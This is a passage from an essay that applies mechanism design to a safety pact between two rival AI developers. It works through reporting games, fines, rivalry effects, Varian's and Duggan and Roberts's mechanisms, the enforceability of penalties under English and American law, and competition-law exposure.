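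Some kinds of small doubt can still break this version, since the 2012 theorem also applies to games with simultaneous moves. If the buyer were unsure of the good's value to him, he might again take a report of "high" as a mistake by a seller who had seen "low". He would then refuse the good, and both could settle on always reporting "low". He has to be confident enough of the good's value to choose correctly when the reports disagree.

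### How much the players must expect of one another

Chen and colleagues prove that when everyone knows the facts, their mechanisms can implement any rule under initial rationalizability, a way of predicting behaviour that assumes less than equilibrium does. It assumes that the players are rational, that each is sure at the start that the others are rational, and so on. Players needn't guess each other's plans correctly, and after a surprising move they can believe anything that fits what they have seen. Chen and colleagues also show that the mechanisms are robust to slight uncertainty about the facts and to a wide range of ways of reasoning.

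In their experiments, a simultaneous report mechanism did well at getting people to tell the truth, with or without perfect information. It also led to efficient investment when both parties could invest and each might fear that the other would capture the benefit. It outperformed several rival mechanisms on honesty and efficiency, and people were willing to use it when they had a choice. That willingness matters for a voluntary pact because most buyers in Fehr and colleagues' experiment had dismissed the arbitrator.

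*Monotonicity and Robust Implementation under Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Catonini, 2024) studies players who look for a rational explanation of an unexpected move before they dismiss it as an error. In one example, each player values an outcome at their own information plus γ times everybody else's. If two players are only initially confident of each other's rationality, and γ is above 1, a game can implement a rule, even approximately, only if the rule picks the same outcome in every state. If they keep looking for rational explanations, efficient outcomes are possible for almost every γ. A buyer who reasoned this way would be less likely to take a challenge as evidence that his good was poor.

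### Sealed reports from A and B

A and B could report simultaneously by each filing a sealed statement about A's conduct, but sealing alone isn't enough. In the settle-or-be-inspected game, B receives 90 whenever A confesses, so B's report would matter only if A had reported "clean". If B trusts A to be honest, it knows that A complied in any case where B's report matters. B would therefore always report "clean", just as if it had heard A's announcement first.

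The pact has to reward B for agreeing with a confession. Suppose B gets the 90 only if it also reported "breach", and otherwise A pays it to the third party. If A is honest, reporting "breach" earns B 90 when the report is right and costs B 20 when it is wrong. B should therefore report a breach whenever it thinks the chance of one is above 18%.

This solves the problem only if B sometimes has reason to believe its evidence. If the pact deterred every breach, B would still dismiss all warning signs. But some breaches may happen without management's approval. Suppose that in 2% of periods, a team at A breaks the rules on its own and A's management then finds out. With the same warning signs as before, a sign means that there is a 28% chance of a breach:

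```
0.95 · 0.02 / (0.95 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.98)  ≈  0.28
```

B therefore reports a breach whenever it sees a sign. A's managers expect B to report 95% of breaches, so they confess any breach, because they would lose 95 on average by hiding it and 90 by confessing. They don't breach on purpose, because they would gain 50 and lose 90. In this equilibrium each company does strictly better by being honest, unlike in the one where A secretly breaches one period in 39.

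Nearly three quarters of B's reports of a breach would be false alarms, and each would cost an innocent A 70 on average. If unauthorised breaches occurred in fewer than about 1.2% of periods, B would stop reporting its warning signs and A could start to cheat. The pact would therefore become less reliable as A's staff became more careful. An auditor might be able to prevent this by occasionally staging mock breaches that left the same signs as real ones, and paying B for reporting them.

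### What would have to be true of B's evidence

All these calculations assume that both companies know how reliable B's evidence is. A's managers confess because they expect B to notice 95% of breaches. If they thought B noticed only half, hiding a breach would seem to cost 50 instead of 90, and they would hide it. B could tell them about its sources, but that might expose the engineer who talked, or show A which leak to close. An outside body could perhaps estimate the error rates for both companies without naming anyone.

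A's managers also have to know what their own staff have done. Eccles and Wegner say their reasoning still applies if a party is slightly unsure of its own preferences, as long as it is surer of them than the other party is. This condition could fail in a large company. If one of A's researchers ran the forbidden model and then moved to B, B might know more about the breach than A's board. The board might then treat B's accusation as new information about its own company, which is when the bad equilibria arise.

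The slight preference for honesty that Kartik, Tercieux and Holden rely on doesn't remove these difficulties. Their result extends to uncertain facts only if no party has exclusive information, meaning that what any one party knows must follow from what the others know. With two parties, B would have to be able to work out everything relevant that A knows. A third signatory with its own source inside A could help meet this condition.

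Simultaneous reports also depend on the two reporters having different interests. In Gans and Holden (2022), *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus*, two randomly chosen computers in a network report which transactions occurred. The mechanism is vulnerable if one group controls both computers, and a group with a large enough share of the network gains by attacking. Two developers who both wanted to hide their breaches would be like a group that controlled every computer. Gans and Holden also say their proof relies critically on common knowledge of the true record, and they only conjecture that it still holds when that knowledge is slightly imperfect.

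The dispute over the baby has a similar weakness, because it assumes Bess doesn't mind if Anna keeps the child. Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's problem*, considers a claimant who doesn't value the object and only wants to deprive her rival of it. Gans and Holden accept that if the claimant is malicious enough, their mechanism works only with a large fine.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* still lists finite, direct mechanisms for parties with incomplete information among the field's main unsolved problems. In a direct mechanism, the parties report what they know. A and B would probably want a pact of that kind, since their managers and lawyers would have to understand it before they signed.

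## Does rivalry between the developers break the mechanism?

In the games so far, each company has counted only its own money. But if A and B compete for the same customers and engineers, B also gains when A pays a fine. The students in Melbourne paid to hurt partners who had angered them, and a competitor might do the same even without anger, because it expects to profit.

Suppose each company counts a dollar lost by the other as a 50-cent gain for itself, and a dollar gained by the other as a 50-cent loss. The settle-or-be-inspected game then fails. If a guilty A settles, it pays the fine of 60 and gives B 40, which is as bad for it as losing 120. An inspection costs A 125 on average, but it also costs B 20, so A counts it as a loss of only 115 and refuses to settle. A won't confess either, because giving B 90 is as bad for it as losing 135. B gains by challenging every report of "clean".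 Even when the report is true, B pays a fine of only 20 and values A's loss of 70 at 35.

### Sending every payment to a third party

The pact can remove part of the problem by sending confession payments and settlements to the third party as well. A guilty A then loses 90 by confessing and 100 by settling, whatever it thinks of B. The result now depends on *F*, the fine that B pays when A accepts an inspection. The table shows each company's payoff, in millions of dollars, including the value it puts on the other's losses:

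| B's fine | B, after challenging an innocent A | Guilty A settles | Guilty A accepts inspection | B, after challenging a guilty A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | −100 | −115 | 50 |
| 40 | −5 | −100 | −105 | 50 |
| 60 | −25 | −100 | −95 | 2.5 |
| 70 | −35 | −100 | −90 | −7.5 |

At a fine of 20, B profits from false accusations. At 40, it loses 5 on each one, and a guilty A still settles. At 60, a guilty A would rather be inspected, because the inspection hurts B. B then gains only 2.5 from a challenge, which is half of A's loss of 125 (62.5) minus the fine of 60. Above 62.5, B no longer challenges real breaches. The fine therefore has to be between 35 and 62.5, and anywhere in that range a guilty A does best to confess.

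The pact now relies on rivalry to make B speak up. B receives no money for a successful challenge, so it would have no reason to make one if it didn't care about A's losses.

Whether B challenges also depends on how strong its evidence is. At a fine of 40, B gains 50 from a correct challenge and loses 5 from a mistaken one, so it will challenge whenever it thinks A is more than 9% likely to be guilty. At a fine of 60, it has to be 91% sure. Rivalry thus leaves the drafters to choose between a B that challenges on weak evidence and one that needs very strong evidence, with only a narrow range of fines in between.

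### Stronger and weaker rivalry

If each company values the other's losses at *r* cents on the dollar, written as a fraction, the conditions are:

```
False accusations don't pay:   F > 70r
True accusations pay:          F < 25/r    (a guilty A settles)
                          or   F < 125r    (a guilty A accepts inspection)
```

| Value of a dollar lost by the rival | Fines that work |
|---|---|
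| 10 cents | 7 to 250 |
| 25 cents | 17.5 to 100 |
| 50 cents | 35 to 62.5 |
| 75 cents | 52.5 to 93.75, but a guilty A no longer confesses |

The range is narrowest at about 45 cents, where it runs from 31 to 56. Above 71 cents, no fine can both stop false accusations and make a guilty A confess at a price of 90. A would instead report "clean" and insist on an inspection, partly because it wants B to pay. The pact would still punish a breach, but it would need the inspector every time.

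The drafters don't need to know the exact strength of the rivalry. A fine between 35 and 50 works for any strength up to 50 cents, even if one company is more hostile than the other.

Rivalry also makes it harder for the companies to agree to cancel the fines. If they keep 100 from going to the third party and split it equally, each gets 50 but counts the other's 50 as a loss of 25 to itself, so each gains half as much as it would without the rivalry. If each company valued a dollar lost by its rival as much as a dollar gained itself, an equal split would gain them nothing.

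### How closely do the developers compete?

The 50-cent figure is only illustrative, but competition clearly affects what leading developers will promise. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

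Developers sometimes hold models back despite their rivalry. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

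*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. If B took such a promise seriously, it would want A to succeed and would put a negative value on A's losses. But B would have to agree that A was safety-conscious, which is unlikely just after B has accused A of a breach.

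### Safety rules that depend on the competition

Several developers take rivals' conduct into account in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such provisions, explicit or implied, at six of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly disclose the change. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made adoption of its protocols partly dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September, but it can still adjust security levels for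 a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments of this kind:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
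- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which of these situations it is in. Williams and colleagues see the same difficulty across the industry. Developers struggle to measure the capabilities of their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards confidential. A company might wrongly conclude that a competitor's safeguards are weak and lower its own. If several companies have such clauses, one defector could trigger them all at once. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also warns that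 measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

A message game could supply some of the missing information. If A reports "clean" and B, which would profit from a successful challenge, lets the report stand, other developers have some evidence that A kept its promises. But B might then have to tighten its own safeguards, which gives it a new reason to accuse A. If the tighter safeguards would cost B 10 and a challenge would let B avoid them, the lowest workable fine rises from 35 to 45. The pact could require B to tighten its safeguards even while its accusation is pending, but B would then have to keep paying to match a rival it believes is cheating.

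### Accusations with another purpose

B may also want something from the inspection itself. Suppose that an inspection lets some of A's research methods reach B, which costs A 30 and earns B 30. At a fine of 40, a false accusation now brings B a net gain of 40:

```
 30    value of the secrets to B
+50    half of A's loss of 70 + 30
−40    B's fine
 40
```

The pact could require the inspector to work only on A's premises, tell the arbitrator only "breach" or "no breach", and not work for B for a few years afterwards. B would then have to accept a verdict it couldn't check. Good inspectors would also be harder to find, since many people who could recognise a breach work for developers or hope to.

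A rich company could also use false accusations to drain a poor one's funds. At a fine of 40, three false challenges cost B 120 in fines and cost A 210. B values A's losses at half their amount, or 105, so its net cost is only 15. If A had 200 in the bank, this might be a cheap way for B to put A out of business.

Doubling the fine after each failed challenge would make the campaign much more expensive, but it would also punish honest mistakes. After one mistake, B's next fine would be 80. If A then breached and B challenged, A would insist on an inspection and B would lose 17.5, so A could breach without fear of a challenge.

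Refunding A's 60 when the inspector finds nothing works better. An innocent A then loses only 13 on average, so a fine of 15 is enough to deter false accusations. A guilty A still confesses, because lying would be as bad as losing 93.5. But it would lie if the inspector caught 57% of breaches instead of 60%. A poor company would also have to cover the 60 until the verdict.

Timing can do even more damage. Suppose A is about to launch a product, and an inspection would delay it, costing A 80 in sales and bringing B 40. At a fine of 40, an innocent A would count the inspection as a loss of 150, so it would settle for 100. B would pay no fine and would value A's loss at 50. The test choice would no longer distinguish an innocent A from a guilty one, and B could extort a settlement before every launch.

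To prevent this, the pact could let launches go ahead during an inspection, but A might then release a product built with the forbidden model before the inspector had finished. Alternatively, the pact could allow challenges only in fixed weeks of the year, so that A could plan its launches around them. That would also let A time its breaches to avoid those weeks and give it longer to get rid of the traces.

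### When being first is worth more than a company can pay

A company can't lose more money than it has, and this limit weakens the game well before the company runs out. In the version where B's fine is 40, a guilty A confesses because an inspection might cost it another 100. If A can pay only 120 in total, it has 55 left after paying its fine of 60 and the 5 for the inspection, so a finding against it can take at most 55. Its expected loss from lying falls to 98, and B's fine is worth 20 to A, which leaves a net loss of 78. Confessing costs 90, so A lies. A needs about 140 available for confessing to remain its best choice.

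The larger worry is that winning the race might be worth more than any company could pay. The value of a breach to A depends on how much it raises A's chance of winning. If being first is worth $50 billion and a breach raises that chance from 50 to 60%, the breach is worth $5 billion. If B's expected loss is also $5 billion, A values that loss at another $2.5 billion, so the penalty would have to exceed $7.5 billion. This is more than 80 times the confession payment in the worked game, and every other payment would have to rise too.

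The companies could deposit the money in advance, which would remove any doubt about whether they could pay. But at an interest rate of 8%, a deposit of $7.5 billion costs $600 million a year, so a smaller developer might have to stay out of the pact.

A could pledge shares instead of cash. If the breach made A worth $205 billion, 4% of its shares would be worth $8.2 billion, slightly more than the gain. The shares would become more valuable if A won, when a fixed fine would be small by comparison. However, whoever received them would own part of a developer and profit from its success, so a safety charity might be a poor recipient. The arbitrator could order the shares sold, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly.

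The penalty could instead take away the lead itself by making A keep its newest model switched off for as much time as it gained from the breach. An arbitrator could check that the model was off more easily than it could value the breach. But A's researchers would remember what they had learned, and B would be more tempted to make false accusations because it would gain directly from A's delay.

Shorter pacts would reduce what A could gain before its next report. None of these measures would deter managers who thought one breach would decide the race and let the winner ignore the arbitrator.

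### Varian's prices for harm

Economists have designed other mechanisms for companies that know more about one another than a regulator does. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) considers a firm whose activity harms another. Both firms know the size of the harm, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to set a tax on the first firm equal to the harm that each extra unit of its activity does, so it asks both firms what the tax should be.

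Suppose A runs *x* units of an activity that the regulator can measure, such as computing time for risky experiments. It earns A 12*x* − *x*² and costs B *x*². Left alone, A would choose 6 units, earning 36 and costing B 36. The best total comes from 3 units. Varian's mechanism has two stages:

```
1. A and B announce a price per unit at the same time, pA and pB.
2. A chooses x, and the regulator makes the payments. They end up with:
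       A:  12x − x² − pB·x − (pA − pB)²
       B:  pA·x − x²
```

A is taxed at the price B named (pB), B is compensated at the price A named (pA), and A pays a penalty if the two prices differ. In the second stage, A chooses *x* = 6 − pB/2. In the first stage, A's announcement affects only its penalty, so it tries to match B's. B can change *x* by changing A's tax, and it wants *x* = pA/2, where the last unit does as much harm as B is paid for it. These conditions all hold only when both announce 6 and A runs 3 units, which leaves each with 9.

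If B expected A to announce 8, B would be overpaid for each unit and would want 4 of them. It would therefore announce a tax of only 4 to encourage A. A would then want to announce 4 as well, so 8 can't be an equilibrium. Varian shows that A doesn't need to know the harm at the start. If the game is repeated, A can copy B's last price while B adjusts its own price in small steps towards the most profitable level, and they will reach the right answer.

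In theory the penalty can be tiny, but a tiny penalty is not enough when the companies are rivals. If A announces 5 instead of 6, it pays a penalty of 1 and B loses 3 in compensation, which is worth 1.5 to A. A larger penalty would stop this, but B can also use the penalty to hurt A. If B announces 12 instead of 6, the activity becomes unprofitable and A shuts it down. A still owes a penalty of 36, which is worth 18 to B, compared with 4.5 if B had been honest.

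### Paying a rival to cooperate

Varian also has a simpler version for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would be better off if they cooperated. Each player first promises to pay the other a sum for cooperating, and then they play. Andreoni and Varian tested it in 1999 with these payoffs, the first player's first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
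|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| First player defects | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

The second player gains 4 by defecting, whatever the first does, and the first gains 3. A promise of 4 to the second player and 3 to the first is therefore just enough to make both willing to cooperate. If each promises one unit more, cooperating becomes strictly better:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
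|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 5, 8 | 4, 7 |
| First player defects | 4, 5 | 3, 4 |

*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) reports that the promises nearly doubled cooperation in Andreoni and Varian's experiment, from 26% to 50%. Half of the choices were still defections, although theory predicts none in this game.

Charness and colleagues ran nine sessions of their own at the University of California, Santa Barbara, using three other versions of the dilemma. In these games, suitable promises gave each player a reason to cooperate only if the other did. This should have made cooperation harder, but players cooperated 43 to 68% of the time with promises and 11 to 18% without. They cooperated most when both promised the same amount, and more often when the payments brought their final payoffs closer together.

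This version works much better under rivalry than a game of accusations does. If each player values a dollar lost by the other at 50 cents, the promises in Andreoni and Varian's game have to rise from 4 and 3 to about 4.7 and 4.3. Rivalry makes paying the other player more painful, but it also makes receiving their money more attractive. The promises can support cooperation as long as each player values a dollar lost by the other at less than a dollar.

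Whoever releases the money must first know who cooperated, which is a problem for A and B. Charness and colleagues compare the promises to deposits held by a neutral third party, as in property sales and construction. A construction client can see whether the building is finished, but a neutral party holding A and B's deposits couldn't see whether A had kept its model switched off. If B had to confirm that A had complied, B could save money and hurt A by refusing.

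### Making each firm report its neighbour

Duggan and Roberts (2002), in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution*, assume that the regulator can see how much each firm pollutes and knows what the pollution costs society, but doesn't know what polluting is worth to the firms. The firms know this about one another. Each firm buys a quantity of pollution for itself and reports the quantity that its neighbour will buy. All of them do so at the same time, and then:

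1. The regulator works out each firm's price from the social cost of one more unit of its pollution. In this calculation it replaces the firm's own purchase with the neighbour's report of it, so a firm can't change its own price.
2. Each firm pays that price for every unit it buys.
3. Each firm also pays a penalty equal to the gap between its report and what its neighbour really bought.

With two firms, each is the other's neighbour. Suppose polluting *q* units is worth 11*q* − *q*²/2 to A and 10*q* − *q*²/2 to B, and the social cost is half the square of the total. The best amounts are 4 units for A and 3 for B, where the marginal social cost is 7. If B buys 3 and reports 4 for A, A's price is 7, and at that price A wants 4. Likewise, if A buys 4 and reports 3 for B, B's price is 7 and B wants 3. Duggan and Roberts prove that this kind of outcome is the only Nash equilibrium in which the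 firms don't randomize. They also show that it survives small doubts about what the firms know, unlike truth-telling in many three-stage games.

A rival could still misuse the reports. If B reports 6 for A instead of 4, A's price rises to 9 and A pays 8 more for its 4 units. B values A's loss at 4 and pays a penalty of only 2. A penalty three times as steep would stop this misreport, but B could then hurt A by making A's report wrong. If B bought 4 units instead of the 3 that A had reported, B would lose 0.5 and A would lose 7, through a higher price and the penalty.

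One of Duggan and Roberts's extensions comes closer to competition by letting each firm's output harm the others' business. A firm can then buy changes in its competitors' pollution as well as its own. With two firms, each pays twice the social cost for each extra unit of its own pollution, and the social cost once for each unit it removes from its rival's. These prices lead to the pollution levels that are best overall, counting the harm the firms do to one another. Applied to AI developers, the extension would let B pay to slow A down. But some of the harm to B would be customers leaving for a better product, and a regulator may not want to protect B from that. The extension also covers only harm from a rival's output, so a firm that benefits when its rival is fined can still misreport.

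### What changes when the regulator is a party

Both mechanisms give a regulator a permanent place in the game, which would help A and B most with participation. In the example of Varian's mechanism, A earns 36 if left alone and 9 under the mechanism, so it wouldn't volunteer unless B paid it at least 27. A regulator can require it to take part. Duggan and Roberts offer a gentler method that charges a firm only for pollution above its earlier level and refunds it for any reduction. No firm then loses by joining, but the regulator gives up revenue, and the heaviest polluters get the largest allowance.

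However, the companies can collude to take money from the regulator. In Varian's example, they could agree that A will announce 7 and B will announce 5. A would then run 3.5 units, and the regulator would pay out 7 more to B than it collected from A in tax, but recover only 4 through the penalty. Varian suggests making the penalty proportional to the gap between the announced prices, and high enough to make such deals unprofitable. With three or more companies, Duggan and Roberts have two neighbours report on each one. They prove that no two companies can then both gain by deviating together.

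In these mechanisms, the regulator measures what a firm does, and the firms report what that activity is worth or how much harm it causes. For A and B, measuring what a firm did is the hard part. Duggan and Roberts acknowledge that regulators can often see only total pollution and can't easily trace it to particular firms, a case they leave for later work. If a regulator could measure A's computing time and check its safeguards, it could punish the breach directly. It might still use Varian's mechanism to set the price of permitted but risky work, if the companies cared little enough about hurting each other.

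## Would courts, arbitrators and competition law let the fines stand?

Every game described so far assumes that somebody can make the loser pay. If A refused to pay, B or the third party would have to ask a court to enforce the fine. American and English courts refuse to enforce some penalties, even ones that companies have freely agreed to.

Even a modest chance that a court will refuse enforcement can stop the settle-or-be-inspected game from getting a guilty A to confess. A loses 90 by confessing, or 60 + 40 = 100 by lying and then settling. If A thinks the chance that a court will cancel the 60 is more than one in six, it expects to lose less than 90 by lying, so it lies.

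### The American rule

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that American judges often follow, lets parties fix the damages for a breach in advance. The amount must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. A court will treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Taking difficulty of proof into account helps A and B, because nobody could say exactly what B loses when A runs an unsafe model.

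But the designer of a message game sets the fine by what a liar could gain, not by what the victim loses. In Fehr and colleagues' main experiment, the fine was 250, although the largest lie about a good worth 260 cost the seller only 120. An economist could tell the judge that nobody was supposed to pay the 250, but the judge might reasonably take this as an admission that the figure had nothing to do with compensation.

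A fine may also be hard to enforce when the breach does no visible harm. A might run the forbidden model for a month without an accident, and B might lose no customers. The Daily Journal describes a Californian case in which a buyer had put down a nonrefundable deposit on a house. The court reasoned that a seller who resells for more than the original price has lost nothing, so keeping the deposit would be an unenforceable penalty. A could similarly argue that B lost nothing from the breach, so the fine is a penalty too.

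### English law since 2015

The current English test for penalties suits a safety pact better. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lords Neuberger and Sumption wrote that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the contract performed. They added that a clause meant to deter is not necessarily a penalty, and that the innocent party's interest may go beyond compensation.

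The UK Supreme Court decided two disputes together, according to its press summary of the case (2015). Mr Makdessi sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke that promise, he lost the last two instalments of the price and could be made to sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill. The other dispute was over an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park by almost an hour. The court upheld the terms in both, although neither sum measured anyone's loss. The buyer had an interest in Mr Makdessi's loyalty, and the car park's owners in keeping spaces free for shoppers.

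B could similarly argue that an accident at A would damage the whole industry, so its interest in A's safeguards goes beyond any loss it could put a figure on. The judges also said that courts should start from a strong presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power know best what is legitimate in a contract they negotiate. Two large AI developers fit that description quite well. B would find it harder to explain why its interest requires A to pay a charity, because the judges said that nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing the other side.

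If B lost this argument, it could not collect any of the fine, because an English court would refuse to enforce the clause, not reduce the penalty to a reasonable size. B could still claim ordinary damages, but it would have to prove the breach.

### Which payments are most at risk?

The English rule applies only to payments triggered by a breach of contract. If a contract obliges A to do something and makes it pay for failing, the payment can be a penalty. If the contract merely says that A will pay when a certain event happens, it can't be. Judges look at the substance of a term, however, so relabelling a penalty won't save it. American courts also look behind penalties disguised as a choice. Applied to the settle-or-be-inspected game, these principles suggest roughly the following:

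| Payment | Trigger | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A pays B 90 | A confesses a breach | Safe if B's expected loss is of that order |
| A pays the third party 60 | B challenges A, rightly or wrongly | Arguably the price of a procedure |
| A pays B 40 | A chooses to settle | Probably an ordinary option |
| B pays the third party 20 | A chooses inspection | Probably the price of making a challenge |
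| A pays 100, none of it to B | The inspector finds a breach | The most exposed |

Even an innocent A has to pay the 60. This might help the fine stand in an English court, because the payment doesn't depend on a breach. Refunding the 60 to a company that the inspector clears would make the fine look more like a penalty, because only guilty companies would bear it.

The payment of 100 deters a guilty A from risking inspection. If A thought there was more than a 42% chance that a court would cancel it, A would expect an inspection to cost less than the settlement of 40, and the test would fail. The drafters could reduce this risk by tying the 100 to a loss B would plausibly suffer and giving B at least part of the payment. But B would then have a stake in the inspector's verdict, which would change the incentives the game relies on.

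The developers could also replace the promise not to run the model with a price for running it. Courts enforce prices without asking whether they are proportionate. But the developers would then be selling permission to do something dangerous, which might be hard to defend in public and would give up whatever moral force the promise had.

### Bonds, deposits and bank guarantees

By the early 16th century, people in England commonly secured a promise with a bond, according to the Cavendish judgment. The debtor agreed under seal to pay a large fixed sum, and the bond lapsed if he kept his promise. Such a bond would have suited A and B well, because the creditor could sue for the sum without proving any loss and could set it well above what he stood to lose. Courts of equity began to limit these claims to the actual loss. Statutes of 1696 and 1705 extended this approach to the common-law courts,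 and by the end of the 18th century it had become mandatory. In the US, the Restatement likewise makes a penal sum in a bond unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss.

Depositing the money at the start changes who has to go to court. If A and B each place funds in escrow, a neutral holder keeps them and pays them out under agreed instructions. After a challenge, the holder pays the 60 to the third party, and A must sue to get it back. The legal test stays the same, since under the Cavendish judgment a deposit forfeited for a breach can be a penalty. But A would have to bring a public lawsuit and explain why it was accused, which might well deter it. A cautious holder may freeze the funds if the companies give conflicting instructions, so the instructions should depend only on documents that the arbitrator issues.

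Banks already sell a product that works this way, the standby letter of credit. The bank promises to pay as soon as it receives specified documents, then recovers the money from its customer. It doesn't investigate whether anyone broke a contract, although courts can stop payment in cases of fraud. A message game needs this arrangement because its payments depend on recorded statements. The bank could pay the 60 on receiving B's signed challenge. A would not have to lock up cash for years, but it would have to pay the bank's fees and convince the bank that it could repay.

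Arbitration lets the companies choose the arbitrator, fix the rules in advance and keep the hearings private. A court asked to enforce the award normally doesn't reconsider the merits, so a fine is probably safer in an award than as just a clause in the contract. But the arbitrator has to apply some country's law, and according to the Supreme Court's summary, all other developed legal systems have a rule similar to England's. A and B therefore can't expect to escape the rule just by choosing another country's law.

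### When refusing to enforce a contract helps the parties

A court that cancels terms doesn't necessarily harm the parties. In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite study a buyer and a seller who know that an event they can't describe when they sign may happen. The court can see afterwards whether the event has happened, and either upholds the contract or voids it and lets them negotiate a new one.

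The seller in this model dislikes risk, so she values a court that will release her from a deal that has become ruinous. But each side also invests in the relationship, and is less willing to do so if a court might void the contract. Suppose B could spend 20 adapting its research to the pact, and this would bring it 30 if the pact held and nothing if a court voided it. B would invest only if it thought the chance of voiding was below one in three. Anderlini and colleagues find that the best court voids contracts only in events that impose high risk the parties couldn't insure against, and follows precedent so that the parties know what to expect.

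They argue that American courts already behave somewhat like this. In one of their examples, a company had a contract to harvest timber on government land. The government cancelled the contract after a fire on neighbouring property required unforeseen remedial work, and the court upheld its right to do so.

A developer could try the same defence. If a new training method made the forbidden model worth 900 to A when both companies had expected 90, A might say that keeping the pact had become a burden neither company had foreseen. A court like the one in this model would take that seriously, because it maximizes the two parties' expected gains. It gives no weight to the public, who might most want the pact to hold when a model turns out to be far more powerful than expected.

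The mechanism behind Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem needs a court with wide discretion and arbitrary systems of communication, which Anderlini and colleagues say "clearly go beyond anything seen in practice". The court in their own model has a much more limited role, and contracts remain incomplete and inefficient.

### Arrangements that businesses do use

Many partnership agreements contain a clause that comes close to a message game, called a buy-sell clause or Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's share or sell her own at that price. Suppose two partners each own half of a company, and both know that a half is worth 60. If the first names 50, the second buys and gains 10 at his expense. If he names 70, she sells and gains the same amount. He does best to name 60, and a court can enforce the sale without valuing the company.

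This is an announcement followed by a test choice, with no fine and no accusation. A known weakness is that one partner can name a low price when the other is too short of cash to buy. The economists Richard Brooks, Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier reported in 2010 that many agreements include these clauses but partners rarely trigger them. They attribute this to unequal information about what the business is worth. In their model, and largely in their experiments, owners preferred to make a simple offer to buy or to sell, and sometimes failed to agree at all.

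Final-offer arbitration also uses recorded proposals. Each side submits a figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of them. If the arbitrator thinks 50 is fair and the parties submit 40 and 80, the party that submitted 40 wins, so each side has a reason to be moderate. Major League Baseball has settled players' salaries this way since 1974, and most players agree terms before a hearing. But Orley Ashenfelter and co-authors found in 1992 that laboratory subjects bargaining under final-offer rules went to arbitration at least as often as those under ordinary arbitration.

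A and B could use final-offer arbitration to decide how much is owed for an admitted breach. It wouldn't help them establish whether a breach had occurred, because it depends on the arbitrator having some independent idea of the right answer. A buy-sell clause wouldn't reveal a breach that had already ended either, since that breach may no longer affect what either developer wants.

### Would the pact be a cartel?

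A cartel has to catch and punish members who cheat, and a message game would help it do both. Two rivals who promised to hold back their best models, reported on each other and paid fines for disobedience would therefore have to justify the arrangement under competition law, whatever their motives.

Subscribers have already sued AI developers over much less than a system of fines. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive,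 Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say the law forbids the companies to agree to do so.

Amodei had already asked the US government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to permit them through a narrow waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured federal safety requirements but said the work needn't wait for an exemption or new legislation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Their disagreement matters more for a pact with fines than for joint research, because such a pact is much closer to what antitrust law usually condemns.

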